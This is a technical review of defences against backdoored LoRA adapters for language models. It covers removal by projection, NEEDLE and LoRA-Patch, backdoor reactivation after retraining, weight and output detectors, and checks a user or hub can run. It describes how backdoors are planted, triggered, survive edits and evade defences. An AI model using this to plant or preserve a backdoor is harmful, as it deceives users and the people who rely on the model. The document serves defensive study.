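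Training on clean data is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, whether the backdoor is in the base model or in a LoRA added to a clean one. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used LoRAs to plant six backdoors in each of two chat models, then trained those LoRAs further on 100 clean examples. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 99% to 69% on Google's Gemma 3 and 65% on Qwen3. The standard deviations were above 40 points, so the training removed some backdoors and barely affected others.

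### Removing one direction from B

Projection edits the adapter without training it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested a version that estimates how the adapter's output moves when a suffix is added to the prompt, and then prevents the adapter from moving the output that way. The steps are as follows:

1. Run 12 ordinary instructions through the model, alone and with each of six suffixes.
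2. For every matrix that the LoRA modifies, record how much each suffix changes the adapter's contribution BAz, where z is the input to that matrix. This gives 72 difference vectors.
3. Subtract their average, and use an SVD to find the direction u in which the differences vary most.
4. Remove that direction from B.

If u has length one, the last step is

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

The matrix uuᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along u, so I − uuᵀ keeps everything else. Here is an original example with two outputs. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), and the two columns of B are (2, 0), which carries the skill, and (3, 4), which carries the backdoor. Then

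I − uuᵀ = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The backdoor column becomes (0, 0), because (3, 4) is exactly 5u. The skill column becomes (1.28, −0.96), so it loses a fifth of its length and changes direction. A skill column of (4, −3) would have survived unchanged, because it is perpendicular to u.

Fu and Gao's main test used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and a LoRA that answered triggered requests with a malicious command. Across 20 suffixes, including the trigger and similar phrases, projection cut the average ASR from 60.4% to 0.0%. Those tests reused the 12 instructions from step 1, but the ASR also fell from 70.3% to 0.0% on 50 new instructions. The edit took about five seconds. Each matrix needed its own direction, since one shared direction left the ASR at 24.2%.

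The suffixes in step 1 do not have to include the trigger. Projection using polite phrases such as "thank you" also reduced the ASR to zero on an adapter with three different triggers. Fu and Gao explain that multiplying by B stretches vectors most along B's first singular direction, so almost any suffix produces differences that point roughly that way. In the main adapter, the median cosine similarity between this direction and the one found with polite phrases was 0.92.

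The method mostly amounts to removing the adapter's strongest output direction, whether or not that direction carries a backdoor. When Fu and Gao applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They recommend testing an adapter's behaviour first and applying the projection only if that behaviour looks suspicious.

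The edit also harmed the performance of poisoned adapters. In the main test, the edited adapter's perplexity on reference answers was 23.33, barely better than the base model's 24.59 and far worse than a clean adapter's 6.12. Deleting the adapter would also have reduced the ASR to zero. However, some skills survived. An adapter that had learned to begin its answers with a fixed heading did so 100% of the time before projection and 86% of the time after, while the base model never did.

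### Protecting refusals

An edit can also make a model less safe. Kim and colleagues found that a backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing one backdoor direction from Gemma without any precaution raised the share of harmful answers by 14.01 percentage points, or about 105 more harmful answers across 749 harmful requests.

Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor while protecting refusals. It requires a known trigger. The defender averages the model's activations over responses to prompts with and without the trigger, and the difference gives the backdoor direction b. Comparing refusals of harmful requests with compliant answers gives four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. NEEDLE then edits the matrices W that write each layer's results:

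q = b − RRᵀb
W′ = W − q(bᵀW)/‖q‖²

The vector q is the part of b perpendicular to the refusal directions. After the edit, the output of W′ has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

In the two-output example, let b = (0.6, 0.8) and let the first output represent refusal. Then q = (0, 0.8). The backdoor column (3, 4) becomes (3, −2.25), which has no component along b, and the skill column (2, 0) becomes (2, −1.5). The edit leaves both first entries unchanged, but it moves the skill column by 1.5, whereas plain projection would move it by 1.2. In general, if c is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal directions, protecting those directions makes the edit 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as plain projection.

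Edits in early layers also change the inputs to later ones, so NEEDLE works through the layers in order and makes a small correction at each to restore the refusal signal. In the Gemma test above, protecting a single refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.01 to 11.62 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.83.

The next table shows results averaged over the six backdoors, which pair each of three behaviours (an insult, a refusal of ordinary requests and a planted line of code) with two kinds of trigger. ASR and capability loss are both in per cent, and capability loss is the relative fall in benchmark scores.

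| Defence | Gemma: ASR | Capability loss | Qwen: ASR | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | – | 99.08 | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | 5.00 | 0.72 |
| Training on clean examples | 69.25 | −0.77 | 65.42 | −2.00 |
| Training on clean answers to triggered prompts | 29.42 | −0.70 | 29.58 | −1.90 |
| CROW, training with a consistency penalty | 5.00 | 14.80 | 63.25 | 4.49 |

The fairest comparison is with training on clean answers to triggered prompts, because that method also uses the trigger. It reduced the ASR to 0.5% for planted refusals but left it at 84% or more for planted code. NEEDLE removed the code completely but was least effective against refusals, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. In that case the backdoor is a refusal, so b and the protected directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, which makes the edit about twice as large by the formula above.

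On Qwen, NEEDLE lowered the share of harmful answers by an average of 3.74 points across six backdoors, but this was due to one backdoor, on which it fell by 28.52 points. On the other five, the share rose by an average of 1.2 points.

### Steering activations instead of changing weights

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the adapter and the base model unchanged and adds fixed vectors to the activations while the model runs. A defender can use the method without knowing the trigger. It estimates a refusal direction for each layer by averaging the activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones, once for the base model and once with the adapter attached. On Llama 3.1, these two directions were less alike for five backdoored adapters than for a clean one.

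In each of the last eight layers, LoRA-Patch changes the activation h to

h′ = h + α_b b + α_o o

where b is now the base model's refusal direction, o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b, and the two coefficients set the strength. Building these vectors takes less than 20 seconds.

Huo and colleagues trained adapters on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and planted backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives percentages averaged over five kinds of backdoor.

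| Model | ASR before | ASR with LoRA-Patch | GSM8K accuracy before | Accuracy with LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.77 | 38.97 | 72.27 | 70.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.74 | 40.20 | 70.60 | 69.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18 | 50.11 | 59.68 | 57.40 |

LoRA-Patch did considerably better than further training on clean data, which left the average ASR above 72% on all three models. But after LoRA-Patch, the triggers still worked between 39% and 50% of the time. It was less effective on adapters for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where it reduced Mistral's ASR only from 78.59% to 71.12%.

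Stronger steering removed more of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. For one backdoor on Llama 3, it lowered the ASR from 22.22% to 10.10% and accuracy from 72.33% to 66.33%. The choice of layers mattered even more. Steering the middle layers reduced both the ASR and accuracy to zero, while steering all layers gave an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of zero. A model that can no longer do simple arithmetic is unlikely to give useful harmful answers, so the test probably counted broken text as a successful attack.

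LoRA-Patch pushes every response towards refusal, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It is less clear that this would help against a backdoor that makes a model misfile a hotel's emails, and it might worsen one that makes a model refuse ordinary questions. An attacker who anticipates the defence can also weaken it. Against adapters that Huo and colleagues trained to counter LoRA-Patch, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 21.50% in relative terms, down from 55.58%.

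### Whether the backdoor is gone

A low ASR after an edit shows that the trigger no longer works, but the weights may still contain most of what made it work. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) made this argument about earlier defences and proposed briefly retraining a cleaned model on poisoned examples to test whether the backdoor returns, which is called reactivation. The paper also describes an attack that reactivates backdoors using only queries to the model.

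Fu and Gao applied such a test to edited LoRAs. They merged each one into the base model, attached a new LoRA and trained it on five poisoned examples. The loss during the first epoch (one pass through the five examples) measures how badly the model predicts the poisoned answers, so a low loss means the model could already predict them fairly well before this training.

| Starting point | ASR before training (%) | After one epoch (%) | After two epochs (%) | First-epoch loss |
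|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.270 |
| Clean adapter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |
| Projection of B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.399 |
| Published projection of both sides of BA | 0.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 0.480 |
| NEEDLE, adapted to edit only B | 58.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.080 |
| LoRA-Patch, adapted to edit only B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.235 |

After one epoch, the ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for these edits and for several standard pruning methods. The edited adapters learned the backdoor faster than a clean base model did, which is evidence of a hidden residue. Their first-epoch loss was also much lower, at 0.399 after projection compared with 2.270 for the base model. If the loss is the usual average per token, the edited model gave a typical token of the poisoned answer a probability of about 67%, and the base model gave it about 10%. The results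 after two epochs can't show whether a residue remained, because by then five examples are enough to plant the backdoor in a clean base model.

Several controls support this reading. Setting B to zero removed the head start completely, as did randomly rotating the poisoned B, which keeps its size but scrambles its directions. Adding enough random noise to more than double the adapter's size did not remove it. The head start depended on how much of the trigger's effect remained in the weights. One round of projection on both sides left 58% of the difference that the suffixes made to the adapter's output, and the ASR after one epoch was 100%. As further rounds reduced this remainder to 28%, 23%, 17% and 12%, the ASR fell to 75.0%, 41.7%, 8.3% and 0.0%. By then, the projections had removed two thirds of B, measured by its norm.

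Projecting only B has another weakness if a user continues training the edited adapter itself. The gradient for B is proportional to g(Az)ᵀ, where g describes how the loss responds to the layer's output. Projection doesn't change A, so Az still responds to the trigger, and a single training step can start putting u back into B. Fu and Gao found a gradient along the removed direction in all 168 of the matrices they checked. This weakness can't explain the results in the table, because merging the adapter into the base model leaves no separate A to train.

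The rows for NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch test versions that Fu and Gao built, which change only the adapter's B matrices. The original NEEDLE edits the output matrices of the whole model, and the original LoRA-Patch changes no weights. Kim and colleagues list relearning as a question for future work. LoRA-Patch leaves the backdoor in the adapter by design, so it would return if somebody ran the adapter without the patch.

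How much the residue matters depends on how the adapter is trained next. An attacker who can slip five poisoned examples into a user's later training gains little from the residue, because they could plant the backdoor in a clean model with only one more epoch of training. The residue would be more dangerous if ordinary training could revive the backdoor, but these reactivation tests all used poisoned examples, so they don't show whether it can.

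### A proposed repair

Fu and Gao's repair removes more of the adapter and replaces what it removes. For a rank-8 LoRA, it projects six directions out of both A and B. This alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero after one epoch, but the ASR was still 100% after two, as it was for the base model. The full version also replaces the six directions with ones from a clean reference adapter. With this version, the ASR after two epochs was 25.0% on the original 12 test prompts and 43.3% on a larger set of 50, and it reached 100% after the third.

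Most of this resistance seems to come from the reference adapter. On the same 50 prompts, a clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples had an ASR of 42.0% after two epochs, almost the same as the repaired adapter. Its perplexity was slightly better, at 6.12 compared with 6.54. A defender who has a clean adapter for the same task could use it instead of repairing the suspect one. Repair is worthwhile only if the two directions kept from the suspect adapter carry a skill that the reference lacks, which Fu and Gao did not measure. With a reference trained on only 100 examples, the ASR on the 50 prompts was 81.3% after two epochs.

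The repair's success also depended on the kind of backdoor. When the trigger was a sentence structure or a combination of two clauses, the ASR still reached 100% after two epochs. On another model, InternLM2.5-1.8B, removing six directions without adding a reference did not stop the backdoor from fully reactivating in the first epoch.

Simple projection failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the original trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao attribute this to a backdoor spread across all eight directions of the LoRA. They had to shrink the whole of B to 30% of its size before the trigger stopped working, which weakens everything else in the adapter by the same factor. Most of their other experiments used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical of larger models.

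## Inspecting adapters and the composed model

Most repairs also weaken a clean adapter, so a defender needs a reason to suspect an adapter before editing it. The evidence can come from the adapter's weights or from the behaviour of the model that uses it. A second language model can help interpret either.

### Reading the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for backdoors without running the model. Their detector takes the four attention matrices that a LoRA modifies in one late layer. For each it works out the product BA and computes five numbers:

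- the largest singular value
- the overall size of BA, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest.

The reasoning is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the update in a few directions. In an invented example, the largest singular value makes up 0.4 of the total when the values are 4, 3 and 3, and 0.8 when they are 8, 1 and 1.

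The result is 20 numbers per adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which combines these numbers into a single score, to separate 400 clean adapters from 100 poisoned ones. It then correctly classified all 100 new adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. They repeated this on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with 100% accuracy each time.

However, the new adapters closely resembled the ones in the training set. The poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to rule out false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would flag none of 50 about one time in twenty.

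Each model family also needed its own detector. The most informative of the five numbers was the kurtosis for Llama, the entropy for Gemma and the largest share for Qwen. A defender using a different base model would have to assemble a new set of clean and poisoned adapters before checking any others.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) report wider transfer in *PEFTGuard*. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier on the weights. Its accuracy was close to 100% in most settings, and it also detected backdoors from attacks, and in adapters of ranks and types, that were missing from its training data. It withstood five methods of altering the weights to mislead it.

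### Why one weight statistic worked on a small model and failed on a larger one

Lelle tried a simpler approach that doesn't need a trained classifier. Lelle computed the typical size of an entry in BA for each of the 196 matrices that the security-filter adapters modify. The test statistic is the standard deviation of these sizes, which is large when training changed some matrices much more than others. A processor can calculate it in under a second.

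The usual measure of such a statistic is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one:

AUC = (pairs in which the poisoned adapter scores higher) / (all pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter)

The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one clean and one poisoned adapter, in which the poisoned adapter scores higher, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lelle's test on the larger Qwen model had 4 clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, which makes 76 pairs. The poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of them, so the AUC was 0.645.

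| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, variation in size between matrices | AUC, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On the smallest Qwen model, the statistic separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one. At 7 billion parameters, the random seed for training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Adding more clean adapters to the comparison would not help, because their scores already covered most of the range of the poisoned ones. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

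The perfect score on Llama is weak evidence because, with only three adapters of each kind, a useless statistic has a one in ten chance of completely separating the two kinds in one direction or the other, and Lelle tried many statistics.

Thresholds did not transfer between ranks either. The threshold for rank-16 adapters missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. The statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters within each rank, so a defender could use clean adapters of each rank to set a threshold for that rank.

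### Trying possible triggers

Lelle's other detector runs the model. It puts a series of prefixes in front of known prompt injections and counts how often the filter labels them harmless. If r₁ to r_m are the rates for m prefixes, the two test statistics are

mean attack rate = (r₁ + … + r_m) / m
outlier gap = (largest rate) − (mean attack rate)

Suppose the hotel tries 20 words on its email sorter. If one word makes it misfile 90% of complaints and the others have no effect, the mean rate is 4.5%, and the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 85.5 percentage points. If ten of the words do this, the mean is 45% and the gap is 45 points. The gap is therefore better for detecting a backdoor that few inputs trigger, and the mean is better when many do.

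Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear all four clean adapters, then counted how many of the 30 poisoned ones exceeded it.

| Prefixes in the test | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger and five similar phrases | 30 | 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with the similar phrases | 30 | 30 |
| 15, without the trigger or anything similar | 25 | 26 |

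All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned training examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. The tests without similar phrases still caught the stronger backdoors because those backdoors also responded weakly to citations of other technical standards, which remained in the list.

A trigger was much harder to find when the test included no prefixes related to it. Lelle left out all such prefixes and repeated the test on three adapters with the longer trigger made of common words. Their gaps were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean adapter. The mean worked somewhat better, with two of the three adapters above the threshold and the third on it.

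The thresholds for the small Qwen model did transfer to other base models. They flagged all six poisoned adapters in a test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and all three on Llama, and cleared the one clean adapter in each test. But some of the prefixes in these tests resembled the trigger. The gap threshold of 2.5 points also leaves little room for error. Each of the 60 test messages is worth 1.7 points, and a clean adapter from the experiment with the longer trigger had a gap of 3.1 points on the full list, so the threshold would have wrongly flagged it.

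An automatic search can replace the fixed list. Lelle started with 64 random prefixes and repeatedly changed the best ones to make the filter more likely to answer "harmless". This perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. An older method called STRIP adds harmless text to an input and treats a model as suspicious if its answer stays the same. It ranked all three clean adapters as more suspicious than the poisoned ones, because the clean adapters' answers changed less.

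All these probes require the tester to define the wrong behaviour. This is simple for the filter, which has only two answers, only one of them useful to an attacker. With a chatbot, the tester would have to decide whether to count insults, refusals, bad links or something else, and would miss the backdoor if they counted the wrong thing, even when a probe contained the trigger.

### A language model as reviewer

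Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used another language model to recognise wrong behaviour. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to write code for web requests. The backdoor made that code contact a different address when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, six example tasks and one page of evidence. It then estimated the probability that the fine-tuning had also made another change that mattered for security, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

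Bulut tested two kinds of evidence, a summary of the weight changes and a comparison of the two models' outputs.

| Models under review | Poisoned, flagged from weights | Poisoned, flagged from outputs | Clean, flagged from weights | Clean, flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned models | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

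An empty table in the weight summary partly explains the complete failure on LoRAs. The summary has two tables, one of which shows the words that the last feed-forward layer favours more after fine-tuning. This table was empty because the adapters in this experiment modified only attention matrices and left that layer unchanged. The other table, which does cover attention, lists the words that best match the main directions of the weight change. It contained the planted word for 7 of the 48 poisoned adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them. Bulut notes that the result applies to this summary and these two types of LoRA, and does not show that adapters are unreadable from their weights.

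A script compares outputs by running the original and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks together with the correct answers. At each point in an answer, it looks for words to which the fine-tuned model assigns at least twice the probability that the original does. The page lists those that recur in at least three tasks. This takes twelve runs. It needs no trigger because the backdoor makes the planted word slightly more likely even when the trigger is absent. If a word's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tester who reads a hundred answers probably won't see it, but the comparison will show a tenfold increase.

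A one-line script that applied a threshold to the same comparison caught 25 of the 48 poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones, so the language model added 16 detections. The language model could also consider the purpose of the fine-tuning. When a fully fine-tuned model's description said that the change of address was intentional, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 from the weight summary.

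The method has been easiest to apply where the backdoor and the example tasks are closely related. All of Bulut's tasks were web requests, the kind of task the backdoor acted on, and the description said that addresses should stay the same. A backdoor that acts on a different kind of task might not show up in the six examples. Detection also depends on the reviewer. A smaller open-weight model using the weight summary flagged none of the 47 poisoned models.

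### An adapter that makes a model describe its fine-tuning

Composition can itself be a means of inspection. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. The tester attaches it alongside the suspect adapter, so the model runs with the product-wise sum of the two. The training went as follows:

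1. Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 LoRAs, each of which makes the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, when the prompt contains a secret code.
2. They attached 4,660 of these to the base model, one at a time, together with the inspecting adapter. They asked each combination what topic it had trained on and adjusted only the inspecting adapter towards the right answer.
3. They tested the inspecting adapter on the other 100 LoRAs, and a language model scored its answers from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right).

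On Qwen3-4B, the inspecting adapter's average score was 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter gave a score of 1.21, and guessing the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. The adapter scored almost as high, 4.66 and 4.58, on LoRAs with kinds of trigger that were not in its training data. It therefore reveals what a backdoor does without anyone having to trigger it.

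Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the trigger, a three-digit secret code, but it got none of 100 codes right on any of five base models. They suggest that reporting the code is harder than naming the topic because the model has to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises the code, while naming the topic only requires activating the planted behaviour.

The method also transferred poorly to other kinds of fine-tuning. An inspecting adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Every LoRA in the topic test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show whether the adapter would falsely report one for a clean model. Goel and colleagues also warn that the inspecting adapter could interfere with the changes it is meant to describe.

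*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) inspects image classifiers by training a new adapter towards each possible label. If one label takes an unusually small change, that suggests the model already has a shortcut to it.

### What merging does to these tests

The detection results above come from adapters that researchers trained individually. Lelle, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Bulut all planted their backdoors by poisoning the training data, and Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who does the same. The results therefore don't show how well these detectors would recognise an adapter like those in *LoRATK*, where the attacker merges a ready-made backdoor adapter into somebody else's. The closest test that Bulut cites is Gabriel Hurtado's audit, which looks for models that have had their refusals removed. Its 37 harmless models included some merges, so it helps to measure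 false alarms, but not how many merged backdoors a detector would miss.

Weight detectors may do worse on merges for two reasons. Multiplying a module by 0.5 halves every entry of BA, so thresholds based on size no longer apply. The largest singular value's share doesn't depend on overall scale, but it changes when a second module is added. Suppose a suspicious module has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, a clean one has 4, 3 and 3, and they act on perpendicular directions. The suspicious module's largest share is 0.8, but an equal-weight product-wise merge has a largest share of 8/20, or 0.4, the same as the clean module alone.

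The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads only attention matrices, and according to Bulut, so does PEFTGuard. Neither therefore checks the feed-forward layers, where the *LoRATK* backdoors were. Anyone who relies on a detector should check that it reads all the matrices the adapter modifies.

Lelle points out that weight inspection is impossible once somebody has merged an adapter into the base model and its changes to the weights can no longer be recovered. A user who has the exact base model can subtract it, but the result is the sum of all the modules plus rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. By a rough calculation, rounding weights of that size would enlarge the measured change to a query matrix in Lelle's small Qwen model by about 2%, whereas poisoning enlarged it by 0.9%.

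Probing and output comparison work unchanged on a merged model because they need only its answers or probabilities. They measure a backdoor at the strength it has in that merge, so they may miss a diluted backdoor that could become active again when the user raises the coefficient of the adapter carrying it.

### What hubs check

Public hubs mainly look for dangerous code. In 2025, Hugging Face scanned uploads for malware, for unsafe instructions in pickle files (a format that can run commands when a program opens it) and for leaked passwords and keys. A LoRA in the safer safetensors format contains only numbers, so it can pass these scans whatever behavior it was trained to produce. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel describe backdoored models as nearly invisible to static analysis, code review and lists of software components.

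The information that comes with an adapter does not fill this gap. SC Media reports that users often can't tell who created an adapter or whether anyone tested it, and that nothing requires organisations to track or verify changes to adapters.

At one second per adapter, a hub could compute Lelle's statistic for all 8,530 adapter repositories in Kliukovkin's census in less than two and a half hours. But it would need clean reference adapters for every base model and rank, and it would have to deal with false alarms. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner performs as well as Bulut's output comparison did on LoRAs, catching 85% of backdoored adapters and flagging 2.1% of clean ones. Among 8,530 adapters it would find about seven of the nine backdoors and flag about 178 clean adapters, so only 4% of its warnings would be right. A hub could use such a scan to choose adapters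 for closer inspection, but not to ban them automatically.

Security companies and researchers have begun to offer separate tools. Bulut describes a scanner from the security company CrowdStrike that finds the words a LoRA pushes the model towards, then searches for a trigger in the adapters it flags. A talk at a conference of the software security organisation OWASP (2026) presents an open-source kit for use before merging, which combines behavioural probes with weight checks.

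### What a user can check

A false alarm does much less harm to an individual user than to a hub, because the user can choose another adapter. The hotel that wants to merge an email sorter with an adapter for polite replies should first find out who made each file, confirm that the adapters' base model is exactly the one the hotel runs, and note each adapter's rank and which matrices it modifies. It should also keep a copy of each file, since the author could later replace the version online.

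Next, the hotel can test each adapter alone on the base model. It has to do this before merging, while any backdoor is at full strength and any weight detector for that base model and rank still applies. The hotel can compare the adapted model's outputs with the base model's on its own emails, have a capable language model look for changes that the adapter's description doesn't explain, and try a varied list of prefixes. An accuracy test on ordinary emails is still useful for checking how well the adapter works.

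The hotel then has to test the exact combination it will use, because safe adapters can be unsafe when combined. The test must use the same files, coefficients, merging rule and software version, since two programs can compute different sums from the same settings. It should repeat the tests run on the separate adapters and add some plainly harmful requests.

Comparing outputs could also show what one adapter contributes to a merge. The hotel would run the merged model with and without the sorter, keeping the other coefficients the same, and list the words that the sorter makes more likely. The list would include effects that appear only when the other adapter is present. This extends Bulut's method, which compared fine-tuned models only with their base model.

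The hotel should test the combination again after any change, including a new version of the base model, a different number format or further training. Saving the test emails, prefixes and results makes retesting easier and lets the hotel compare the new model with the last one it accepted. If a test result looks suspicious, repeating the merge with a different adapter left out each time can help find the one responsible.
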